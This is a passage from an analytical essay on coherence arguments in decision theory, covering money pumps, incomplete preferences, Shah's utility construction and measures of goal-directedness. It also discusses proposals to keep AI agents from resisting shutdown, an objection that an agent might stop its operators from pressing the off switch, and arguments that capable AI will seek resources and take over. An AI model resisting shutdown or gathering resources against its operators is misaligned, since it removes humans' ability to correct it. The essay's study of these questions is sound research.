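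An agent can still lose money this way. If it tossed a coin whenever its preferences had a gap, it would accept both trades a quarter of the time. So an agent with gaps needs some way to avoid losses that its preferences permit.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley proposes a policy under which an agent never chooses an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up the egg for the album has turned down A, so it will refuse A−, which is worse than A, and keep the album. It doesn't prefer A− to the album, so it doesn't give up anything it prefers by refusing.

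Thornley also proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what trades are coming, and that it can reason backward from its later choices. The assumptions about knowledge and reasoning are fair, because an agent that lacked either could lose money whatever its preferences. Suppose the agent first chooses between X and moving on to a choice between Y and Z.

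1. The agent moves on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. Otherwise it would have seen this in advance and taken X.
2. Suppose the policy now makes it act against its preferences. Then one option, say Y, is worse than X, so the policy forbids it. The agent has to take Z, even though Z is worse than Y.
3. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both options are therefore worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

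Thornley says the proof extends easily to larger sets of choices, and it does if the agent applies the policy to where a step leads as well as to its final choice. Suppose that after swapping the egg for the album, the agent can either keep the album or move on to a choice between the egg minus $1 and the egg minus $2. It has a gap between the album and each of these, so its preferences let it move on. But the policy would then forbid both options, so the agent has to notice this before moving on and keep the album.

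The policy as worded also allows one kind of waste. Suppose the trader offers the album for the egg and, if the agent accepts, then offers the egg plus a dollar for the album. An agent that refuses the first trade keeps the egg when it could have had the egg and a dollar. It still followed the policy, because it never chose anything worse than what it had earlier turned down. An agent can avoid both problems by comparing whole plans instead of single trades.

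### Petersen's rule

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, for choosing among plans. The agent lists the plans still open to it and discards any plan if it strictly prefers another on the list. If it is indifferent between a remaining plan and a discarded one, it discards the remaining one too. Finally, it discards any plan to which it strictly preferred an acceptable alternative at an earlier point. It may follow any plan that is left.

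In Chang's pump, the agent's plans lead to A (the egg), B (the album) or A−. It discards the plan that leads to A− and may follow either of the others. If it trades for the album, its current preferences would allow either A− or B at the second offer, but it has already ruled out A− as worse than A, so it keeps the album. If the trader's second offer is instead the egg plus a dollar, the agent starts by discarding the plan to keep the plain egg. It then takes the first trade and ends up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar.

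Petersen's results require only a condition weaker than transitivity, namely that no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, leads back to its start with a strict preference along the way. When chance plays no part, an agent that meets this condition can't be forced into a sure loss, even if it never looks ahead. If it follows the full rule, it also avoids losses that its preferences merely permit, and never passes up a sure gain. The result still holds when outcomes depend on chance, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent reasons backward, the result holds without that proviso.

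A rule that takes account of the past might gradually remove the gaps in an agent's preferences. Each time the agent refuses an option, it also rules out later accepting anything worse than that option, and after enough refusals it might behave as if it had ranked everything. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues on conceptual grounds, without a proof, that it doesn't happen to an agent that knows which choices it may face. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water might set off arbitrarily toward the hay. We can then predict where it will finish, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay.

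Trammelling can occur when the agent meets options it had not imagined. Suppose it gives up the egg plus a dollar for the album, and the trader unexpectedly offers the plain egg. Although the agent has a gap between the plain egg and the album, it must keep the album because it once turned down something better than the plain egg. Petersen proves a limit on this effect when options fall into separate classes and the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. However many choices the agent faces, it can always choose freely among the best options of the different classes.

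The egg and the album can't be divided this way, because the agent can compare the egg plus $60 with both the egg and the album, but can't compare the egg with the album. The limit therefore doesn't apply to gaps that enough money would close, which probably include most everyday gaps.

### Paying for one's own egg

Gustafsson accepts that Chang's pump doesn't force the agent to trade, and uses it to build one that does. An agent that makes both of Chang's trades pays for something it could have kept for free, so Gustafsson counts the pair of choices as irrational. At least one of the two choices must then be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then the agent can no longer keep the egg for free, and that lost chance is a sunk cost. Gustafsson assumes here that only the options still available should affect a choice, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability. So the first trade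 is irrational whatever the agent does next, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what actually happens afterward.

The general lesson is that an agent shouldn't take a step that might leave it with something worse than its present alternative and can't leave it with anything it prefers. This precaution protects the agent from Chang's trader but exposes it to another, who makes up to four offers and stops when the agent accepts one.

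1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Pay $1 and swap the egg for the album.

The agent reasons backward from the fourth offer, where it has a gap between the egg and the album minus $1, so it might choose either. At the third offer, refusing might therefore end in the album minus $1 and can't end in anything it prefers to the album. Precaution requires it to take the album. At the second offer, it is in effect choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again it might choose either. At the first offer, refusing might end in the egg minus $2 and can't end in anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So the agent pays $1 for an egg it already owns, although it could have kept the egg without paying by refusing all four offers.

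An agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids being exploited. After refusing to pay $1 it won't pay $2, and after refusing the album it won't pay a dollar extra for it. It finishes with the egg or the album and has no reason to accept the first offer.

The dispute is therefore about whether an agent may consider options it can no longer reach. Gustafsson concedes that the argument would fail if an agent could be irrational for breaking its own rule about how to settle such choices, since that would contradict Decision-Tree Separability. Someone might reply that an agent holding the album still cares that it could have kept the egg, because it cares about its own record. For this agent, "the egg minus a dollar, when I could have had the egg" is a different and worse outcome than the egg minus a dollar. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about this for its own sake.

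This has some force as an argument about rationality, but it would have more against someone who makes a real sacrifice for the sake of the past. People who commit the sunk cost fallacy finish a bad film because they paid for the ticket, even though they would rather leave. The agent that keeps its album isn't giving up anything it would rather have.

The argument is much weaker as a forecast about machines. Thornley observes that it would then need a different premise, that advanced agents will in fact ignore options they have passed up when they choose. This premise is false of any agent that adopts Thornley's policy, and avoiding losses is a good reason to adopt that policy. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies the same assumption behind all the types of agent that Gustafsson considers, including those that think ahead. However, the policy requires memory, so a system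 that began each session with no record of the last could make the first of Chang's trades in one session and the second in another.

### Apples, oranges and a coin toss

Dropping completeness and keeping everything else raises a different problem. Lederman describes a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer has a gap between keeping their current holdings and trading two oranges for four apples, and another between keeping their current holdings and trading two apples for four oranges. Someone then offers to toss a fair coin to decide which trade takes place.

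On average the coin toss brings one extra apple and one extra orange, which the consumer would like. A set of utility functions gives the same result. Suppose one function gives apples a weight of 3/4 and oranges 1/4, and another reverses the weights. The apple trade is worth 2.5 on the first function and −0.5 on the second, while the orange trade is worth −0.5 on the first and 2.5 on the second. Each trade is better than staying put on one function and worse on the other, but the coin toss is worth 1 on both, so the consumer prefers it to staying put.

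But the coin toss will end in one of the two trades, and the consumer doesn't prefer either of them to the present holdings. Lederman generalizes this point into a principle called Negative Dominance, under which an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. When preferences are complete, every reasonable theory implies the principle. Lederman proves that when preferences over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes are incomplete, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, given some natural assumptions about where the gaps lie.

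Lederman keeps Negative Dominance, weakens independence and shows that the resulting theory is consistent. Anyone who keeps independence instead has to accept that an agent can prefer a gamble to what it has without preferring any of the prizes to what it has. Both positions have drawbacks, and the conflict is a serious problem for anyone seeking the correct theory of rational choice. But it gives little support to the coherence argument, because the consumer who accepts the coin toss doesn't suffer a sure loss. Whichever way the coin lands, the consumer ends up with something they can't rank below their original holdings.

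### The pizza contract

Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences himself, using his example of a market that wastes nothing. His 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* argued that such a market has gaps in its preferences because it moves only when every trader agrees. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) withdraws this defense and credits the change of mind to an argument by Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher.

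*Why Not Subagents?* uses the example of two friends, David and John, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have a gap between anchovy and each of those two. The egg, the egg plus a dollar and the album follow the same pattern. So does every gap that passes the small-improvement test, and Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness.

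In the original example, offers of new toppings arrive at random. A simpler version shows the waste with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the friends have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy. If it lands tails, they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. If they agree before the toss to give up both vetoes, each does better on average.

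| Plan | Heads | Tails | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Mushroom | Anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | Anchovy | Pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only on heads | Anchovy | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only on tails | Mushroom | Pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If tails were twice as likely as heads, giving up both vetoes would leave the friends with less anchovy overall, which David might not accept. So Wentworth and Lorell let the contract use chance. David gives up the veto with probability one half, which keeps the expected amount of anchovy the same. The only net change is that pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom, which both friends want. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any system with strongly incomplete preferences can improve its prospects this way and will have reason to keep doing so until its preferences match a single utility function.

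The friends could deny that the contract is an improvement, since as a pair they don't prefer the new topping to the old one whether the coin lands heads or tails. A principle that the economists Manzini and Mariotti studied in 2008 would support them. It says that if an agent can't compare the possible results pair by pair, it can't compare the two gambles either. But Lederman points out that the principle stops an agent from preferring a gamble even when it is better in the sense of stochastic dominance, which roughly means that it moves probability from worse outcomes to better ones. It would be odd to defend the rationality of incomplete preferences by refusing an equal chance of anchovy or pepperoni in favor of an equal chance of mushroom or anchovy. Philosophers are still discussing how stochastic dominance applies to agents with gaps, as in Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance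 for Incomplete Preferences* (2025).

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the argument considers only a short-sighted rule, under which the agent refuses a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the new option lower, and that other rules avoid the waste. That is correct, but Thornley's own policy doesn't avoid it here. Whichever way the coin lands, the friends haven't turned anything down before, so the policy lets them refuse both swaps. They need to choose a plan for both results before the toss, as Petersen's rule requires. Of the plans in the table, that rule discards only the one that refuses both swaps. The other three remain acceptable, and the pair has preference gaps between them.

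*Why Not Subagents?* also lists weaknesses in its own argument. The friends are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract, which is hard to explain if they are the same people. The paper suggests that a designer, evolution or the training process might supply the foresight and shape the preferences beforehand. Partners who expect different offers might also fail to find a contract they both like.

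### The choice at the start

Wentworth made the point again in an exchange with Petersen. An agent that uses Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In Wentworth's view, trammelling still occurs, but all of it happens in the first instant.

The pizza table supports part of this. A single utility function could be a weighted average of David's utilities and John's. If David's share of the weight is below 1/3, the best plan is to accept only on tails. If it is between 1/3 and 2/3, accepting both swaps is best, and if it is above 2/3, accepting only on heads is best. Each of the three acceptable plans is therefore what some expected-utility maximizer would do, and an observer who watched the friends carry out one of them could explain everything they did with a single utility function.

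Petersen replied that this doesn't give the agent complete preferences. Suppose it can choose among the egg, the egg plus a dollar and the album, and it takes the album. Offered the same three things tomorrow, it might take the egg plus a dollar. An observer who inferred from the first choice that the agent prefers the album could not have predicted the second. Petersen also asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself, rather than a pair of subagents negotiating inside it, would strictly prefer to what the rule already tells it to do. Wentworth believed that the bargain between subagents should translate into such a commitment but had not worked out the math.

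The dispute over gaps has practical stakes because Thornley wants to use them to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. An AI system with complete preferences will usually prefer being shut down at one time to being shut down at another, which gives it a reason to interfere with the off switch. Thornley proposes to build agents with preference gaps between courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times. Such an agent wouldn't mind when it was shut down, so it wouldn't give up anything to change the time. Researchers have since begun to test this idea by training agents. Wentworth objected that an agent might arbitrarily settle at the start on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen agreed that free choice among plans at the start isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said that safety also depends on the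 other conditions in Thornley's proposal.

The argument from contracts is the strongest of these objections. It requires neither a trader nor a ban on memory, and it gives the agent its own reason to change. It succeeds against agents that simply refuse any trade they can't rank. Against agents that plan ahead, it shows at most that each run of their behavior may look like that of some utility maximizer. Their preferences leave open which one. This is enough to defeat the claim that avoiding sure losses requires complete preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues from this that designers may build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but fit no overall utility function. But it is not yet a reason to expect that a system with gaps will leave its off switch alone, since an agent can carry out a plan against resistance even if it chose that plan arbitrarily.

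## Utility functions that fit any behavior

Even if the coherence argument showed that every very capable AI system can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer, this would help us predict what such systems do only if some behavior could not be represented that way. Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that all behavior can be.

### A perfect score for twitching

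A policy gives an action for every history the agent might face, where a history is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far. Shah takes any policy and builds a utility function from it:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent's score is the sum of these values over all time steps.

A simple example is a robot that runs for two steps and moves its arm left (L) or right (R) at each step. It observes only its own moves. Its policy specifies a first move, a second move after L, and a second move after R, so there are eight possible policies. A twitching robot starts with L and then always reverses its last move. Another robot always moves left. The table shows how each complete history scores on the utility functions built from these two policies.

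| History | Twitching robot's function | Always-left robot's function |
|---|---|---|
| L, L | 1 | 2 |
| L, R | 2 | 1 |
| R, L | 1 | 1 |
| R, R | 0 | 0 |

The twitching robot moves left and then right, the other robot moves left twice, and each scores 2 on its own function. This is the maximum, because no step is worth more than 1. The other six policies also get the maximum score on their own functions, and the same is true for longer runs. It is true even in a partly random world, because a robot that follows its policy scores 1 at every step, whatever it observes.

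The construction needs one adjustment if the robot's actions affect how long the run lasts. A robot whose policy is to switch off at step two could score more by staying on and then following the policy for ten more steps. The adjustment is to set the utility to 0 at every step after the robot first departs from the policy.

Shah gives two more examples. One agent always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, and another follows a policy generated at random for every possible history. None of these agents seems to be pursuing anything, yet all of them maximize expected utility, and there is no particular way to exploit them. Shah adds that such an agent could even be intelligent, since it might contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build this agent, but that is a fact about AI developers that doesn't follow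 from the theorems.

If we have observed only one run of an agent's behavior, an even cruder function fits it. The research group AI Impacts (2021) points out that the agent could have a utility function that rates the history we observed above every other.

We can't write down any of these functions until we know the behavior. Suchman similarly complained that plans restate the problem of explaining action. If we knew only that the robot maximizes some function of this kind, we couldn't predict which way its arm will move next, let alone whether it will resist being switched off. Shah notes that Omohundro's argument for AI drives begins by defining an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish. The prediction that AI systems will protect themselves and gather resources therefore depends on an assumption about goals that coherence alone doesn't justify.

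### Whole histories and missing lotteries

The construction works because a history includes the agent's own actions. Once the robot has moved left, it can only produce histories that begin with L, so its later choices are all between those histories and can't contradict the first choice. The fruit trader's victim was inconsistent because the trader kept offering the same apple, banana and cherry in different pairs, but a history that the robot has ruled out never becomes an option again.

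*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has wasted $150 if outcomes are cities, but if outcomes are histories, the traveller may value histories that contain a round trip and have paid $150 for one.

Shah's basic setting also has no lotteries. Each action has a known result, so the independence and continuity axioms have nothing to apply to, and the remaining axioms require only a ranking of histories. A partly random world contains lotteries, but a policy shows only how the agent chooses among the ones its own actions produce, and the lotteries produced by two different actions never share an outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent, by contrast, has a preference between any two lotteries over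 the same outcomes. Ngo stresses that these preferences are hypothetical and belong to a single moment, whereas the coherence argument is about observable behavior over time.

### Gambles over fixed prizes

The axioms do exclude some behavior when the outcomes are fixed and the choices are between lotteries over them, as with the Allais tickets. Suppose a machine strictly prefers a certain $2,400 to a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Suppose it also strictly prefers a draw in which 33 of the 100 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, with the rest paying nothing in each case. If the outcomes are sums of money, no utility function fits both preferences.

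This conclusion depends on treating winning nothing as the same outcome in both choices. A common response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosopher John Broome, is that winning nothing in the first choice may be a different outcome from winning nothing in the second. Someone who wins nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 might feel regret that they wouldn't feel in the second choice. Suppose that utility equals dollars except for this regret. Without regret, the first gamble is worth 2,409, more than the sure 2,400. A regret penalty of more than 900 on the one losing ticket brings the gamble below 2,400. In the second choice, where there is no regret, the $2,500 tickets are worth 825 and the $2,400 tickets 816. With this utility function, both of the machine's choices maximize expected utility.

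A defender of the theorems can reply that we often know more about an AI system than what it did in one run. Engineers can copy the system, reset it and make it different offers, so its full behavior includes what it would do in situations that never arise. With enough of this counterfactual behavior, even preferences over whole histories can violate the axioms. Suppose the robot can choose which of two runs a copy of it will perform. It picks "left, left" over "left, right", "left, right" over "right, left", and "right, left" over "left, left". No assignment of utilities to those histories fits all three choices.

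So the theorem has content, and the slogan that any behavior maximizes some utility function is misleading unless it adds "over whole histories". But counterfactual tests alone can't restore content, because Shah's policy already specifies an action after every possible history, including histories that contain these offers. The robot might also treat "left, left, when the alternative was left, right" and "left, left, when the alternative was right, left" as different outcomes, and then its preferences are no longer circular, so someone still has to decide which outcomes count as the same.

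### Maurice and the mountains

Philosophers had already met this problem in studying human rationality, and they call it the problem of individuating outcomes. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains for home.

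Maurice's preferences are circular but don't seem foolish, and we can remove the circle by dividing "home" into two outcomes. He then ranks staying home without cowardice first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying home as a coward last. In other cases such redescription is plainly right. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, cites the economist Amartya Sen's example of a guest who takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but who takes the small apple when offered both apples, leaving the large one for the host. The guest is being polite, which a description of the fruit alone leaves out.

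But the same method of redescribing outcomes can make any circular preferences transitive. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor named Herb who cares only about returns, yet prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive. The method requires no facts about cars or Herb. If we may redescribe outcomes freely, no set of choices can show that someone has violated an axiom.

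Broome used this against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. The moderate Humean of *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) holds that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. Broome argues that this position is unstable because free redescription makes every combination of practical preferences acceptable. He proposes restricting redescription. In one version, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In another, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires indifference between those that don't differ in such a way. Maurice may then be able to appeal to cowardice, but Herb can't appeal to the name of the other share.

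This restores content to transitivity, but only if we have a theory of which differences are worth caring about. Filipović doubts that anyone can supply one without begging the question. Suppose Maurice's reason is that he would feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them at home. It is hard to say whether feeling silly counts as a relevant difference without first deciding whether his preferences are rational. A machine might also respond to distinctions that Broome's theory rules out, and calling the machine irrational would not help anyone predict what it does.

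*Rational preference* (Dreier, 1996) defends the Humean approach. According to Filipović, Dreier allows Maurice to divide "home" into two options but then holds him to everything the new ranking implies. Maurice must prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering, even though he can never choose between them, since staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. Dreier thinks Maurice can tell which he prefers by imagining the comparison. If his answer doesn't fit the ranking, his preferences are still intransitive.

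This resembles the appeal to counterfactual behavior, and it does make a violation possible. But Herb could give all the required answers and still have preferences that look arbitrary. Mamou objects that someone whose reasons are as good as Maurice's can also fail the test. Mauricette has the same three preferences, but her special reason concerns Rome, where she gets homesick if she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer home to mountaineering in the imagined comparison. Dreier could widen the test to cover every such pair, but Mamou thinks this would demand too much of the agent. The wider test also wouldn't help with the twitching robot, which may be unable to consider an imaginary choice.

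The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another response, which is to accept that every agent fits the theory and use it only to organize what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires. That is a reasonable use, but it can't support the coherence argument's predictions, because the description would fit any possible agent. The encyclopedia also mentions empirical rather than moral limits, under which the best description of an agent balances accuracy against simplicity. These are more promising for machines, since they don't require a theory of what machines ought to want.

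### Values for states only

The most direct way to block Shah's construction is to assign values to states of the world rather than to histories. In the version Ngo examines, a state's utility is its own fixed value plus the expected utility of the best course of action from there. If only cities and money matter, the traveller who goes in circles no longer counts as maximizing utility, because the traveller could have stopped in the best of the three cities and saved the later fares.

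Defining utility only over individual states also excludes some reasonable aims. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not contain enough information to show whether this has happened, because records from earlier years could be lost or false. Shah suggested to Ngo the case of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo adds that people who care about virtues or duties are better described as valuing histories, and that limits on the time or resources an AI service uses can't be expressed as values of individual states. No coherence theorem requires an agent to value states alone, and whether training favors preferences over outcomes is a separate, empirical question.

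The restriction also permits too much. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because they are now older and remember the trip. If San Francisco before the trip and San Francisco after it are different states, they can have different values, and travelling in a circle is still consistent. We ordinarily ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call this inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing. But Ngo points out that the axioms allow an agent to treat tiny differences as hugely important. To count the circle as inconsistent, we have to group states by the features that people care about, and the theorems don't specify how.

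The twitching robot also passes, because a state can include the motion of the robot's arm. We can give a value of 1 to every state in which the arm is moving and 0 to the rest. If all states have the same value, every policy is optimal, and Wentworth and Lorell had to exclude that case from their toy theorem.

### Short utility functions

Another remedy is to count only simple utility functions. Shah expects an agent that maximizes an explicit, internal utility function would usually be goal-directed, since a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. This restriction deals well with random policies. If the two-move robot runs for 20 steps, there are 1,048,575 histories after which it must act. A random policy needs a separate entry for nearly every one, and so does the utility function that Shah would build from it.

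Shah uses the same distinction to question the common worry that maximizing a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a function gives 1 to good histories and 0 to bad ones, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. Maximizing this slightly wrong function is harmless. The worry makes sense for functions that are wrong about something general, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality.

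However, requiring a simple utility function doesn't exclude the twitching robot. "One point for every change of direction" and "one point for every action that starts with A" are both very short utility functions. The requirement may also exclude agents it should include, since a person's values could take a lot of space to write down.

Xu and Rivera test a related idea in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They look at sparse rewards, which are near zero for most states and transitions, because earning them requires an agent to look several steps ahead. One version of their measure is a ratio:

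G(policy) = probability of getting the policy by optimizing for random sparse rewards ÷ probability of getting it by picking a policy at random

One experiment used 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions. Half were paired with optimal policies for randomly placed rewards, and the other half with random policies. A classifier could partly tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was that optimal policies less often chose actions that left the agent in the same state.

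Requiring rewards to be sparse is a real restriction, because most arbitrary policies are not optimal for any sparse reward. But if transitions can carry rewards, rewarding two of them is enough to make it optimal to twitch back and forth between two states forever.

Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on math problems. They trained some versions on a signal from one random token (a word or part of a word) in each sequence, and others on a signal from every token. A classifier could distinguish the versions by their internal activations, even on a second set of math problems. This shows that the sparseness of a training signal leaves a detectable trace, but not that a model trained on the sparser signal is pursuing anything.

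### Agents and devices

A better test is whether describing a system by its goal predicts its behavior better than describing it as a mechanism. Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018) turn this test into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a system by its physical makeup from explaining it by its beliefs and desires.

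They start with three informal examples. We could say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics predicts it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves can play well without any search. Describing it as a mechanism requires a long list of numerical weights, so it is far shorter to say that it wants to win.

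For the formal test, Orseau and colleagues define a device as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent as something that usually takes the best action for some goal. Let D be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behavior, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand, and let A be the same average for the agent descriptions. If the two kinds start out equally likely, then

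P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. As a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. As an agent, it had the goal of reaching one particular balloon. It didn't have to act perfectly in either role. The table shows how badly each kind of description predicted the triangle's moves, measured as the negative natural logarithm of D or A, so lower numbers are better.

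| Behavior | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The probabilities are rounded. The triangle that went straight to a balloon has a gap of 6.85, which means its moves were about 940 times as likely under the agent description as under the device description. Neither kind of description predicted the random moves well, but the device description did slightly better.

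This test handles Shah's construction because a utility function built to fit one policy has to contain that policy, so it is at least as complicated as the device description and predicts no better. The test classifies the twitching robot as a device because "reverse your last move" predicts its behavior perfectly and no goal involving a balloon does. But Orseau and colleagues noticed a version of the same problem when they considered a much wider range of devices and goals. Penalizing devices for computing time but not agents for planning time could make everything look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

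The result also depends on which goals are on the list. The triangle that changed its target is classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to switch partway through. Without switching, its agent score is 92.1, which is worse than its device score of 64.5. A guard assigned to patrol in circles would be classified as a device, because the only goals on the list are balloons. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective, since it reflects what the observer already knows and expects.

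The test can also wrongly classify a device as an agent. In the simulator, the experimenter supplies the triangle's moves. Unless we count the experimenter as part of the system, the triangle that went straight to the balloon was following a fixed list of moves, which the device descriptions could not express. If someone had moved the balloon, the triangle would still have gone to the balloon's original square, but no one could have learned this from a recording of the original run.

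## When capable behavior counts as goal-directed

A goal-directed system acts flexibly to bring about a certain outcome across varied circumstances. If its goal is to reach a balloon, it should change course when the balloon moves and look for a way around when someone builds a wall. Shah relied on an intuitive idea of goal-directedness instead of a definition. The definition here can at least be tested by moving the target or blocking the system's path, then seeing whether the system reaches the same result by other means.

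### A thermostat, a route planner, a chess program and a person

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating whenever the room gets colder than that, whether the cause is snow or an open window. It is persistent, but it has only one way to warm the room and can't close the window. If someone holds a candle under its sensor, the heating stays off no matter how cold the rest of the room gets.

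The route planner on a phone is much more flexible. It searches a huge number of roads, and if the driver misses a turn, it finds another way to the same address. But if the driver parks and goes for lunch, it does nothing to make sure they arrive. Shah cites Google Maps as a system that plans but doesn't try to gather resources or protect itself. A critic replied that Google Maps works only within the map its makers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world and learn from it that resources are useful. Even if that is so, a system can contain this information without acting on it. The critic's other point, which is harder to dismiss, is that if people carry out a machine's plans without being able to understand them, the people and the machine together are goal-directed even if the machine alone is not.

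A chess program adapts to every move its opponent makes but does nothing outside the game. A traditional one won't close other programs to free up memory, because its search covers only chess moves. In the discussion of Shah's essay, someone described how a program that learns to guide its own search might end up closing them anyway. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system often closes a program to recover some. If the system closed something other than the chess program, the chess program could search further and win more often, so training might reinforce a habit of searching very widely early in the game, which uses up memory. The chess program would then cause other programs to close without containing any information about them. Although those programs would still be closed, the chess program wouldn't be goal-directed about the computer, since its habit would fail as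 soon as the operating system changed how it selects programs to close.

Someone trying to get to a wedding will take the train, hire a car if there is no train, and phone a cousin if the car breaks down. People can use almost anything they know to get around almost any obstacle. They also have many goals at once and abandon some of them.

Goal-directedness comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of it in one domain and none in another. The prediction that AI systems will resist shutdown requires a particular kind of goal-directedness, in which a system works around its own operators as well as other obstacles.

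### Two twitching robots

An agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer even if it isn't goal-directed. Suppose a random number generator controls a robot's arm. Shah's construction supplies a utility function that assigns a perfect score to whatever the robot does. One reader objected that a twitching robot might still be dangerous, because it would have a reason to protect itself, since it can't twitch if it breaks. Shah replied that this is true of a robot that tries to twitch as much as possible, but not of a motor attached to random numbers. If the random robot breaks down, the utility function that fits its behavior gives the top score to breaking down at that moment.

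The two robots might behave the same way for years, until someone came to dismantle them. Only the robot that aims at future twitches would have a reason to interfere. Yet both count as expected-utility maximizers, so we can't tell from that description which one to worry about.

Shah also doubts that the theorem adds much to a case for AI risk. If a superintelligent system is dangerous in our world, it would presumably also be dangerous in a world without chance, where it could predict everything. But in that world the axioms require little more than transitivity, and it would be very strange if that alone implied that an AI system will take over the world.

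Shah sees the theorem as a way to summarize choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a full list of an agent's choices between them needs 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes gives the same information. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers determine all its choices among them. The theorem allows any ten numbers, and how dangerous the agent is depends on which numbers it has.

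### The missing premise

A more recent exchange under Shah's essay shows what the argument is missing. One commenter said Shah's objection misses how coherence arguments work in practice. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score, usually bases the score on later results. A strategy that runs in circles scores badly, and so does an agent that places enormous value on histories full of circular trades. Training would therefore remove such preferences, even if the theorem permits them.

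Another commenter answered that the argument for danger has two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to a highly competent agent, it will seek resources, resist shutdown and so on.

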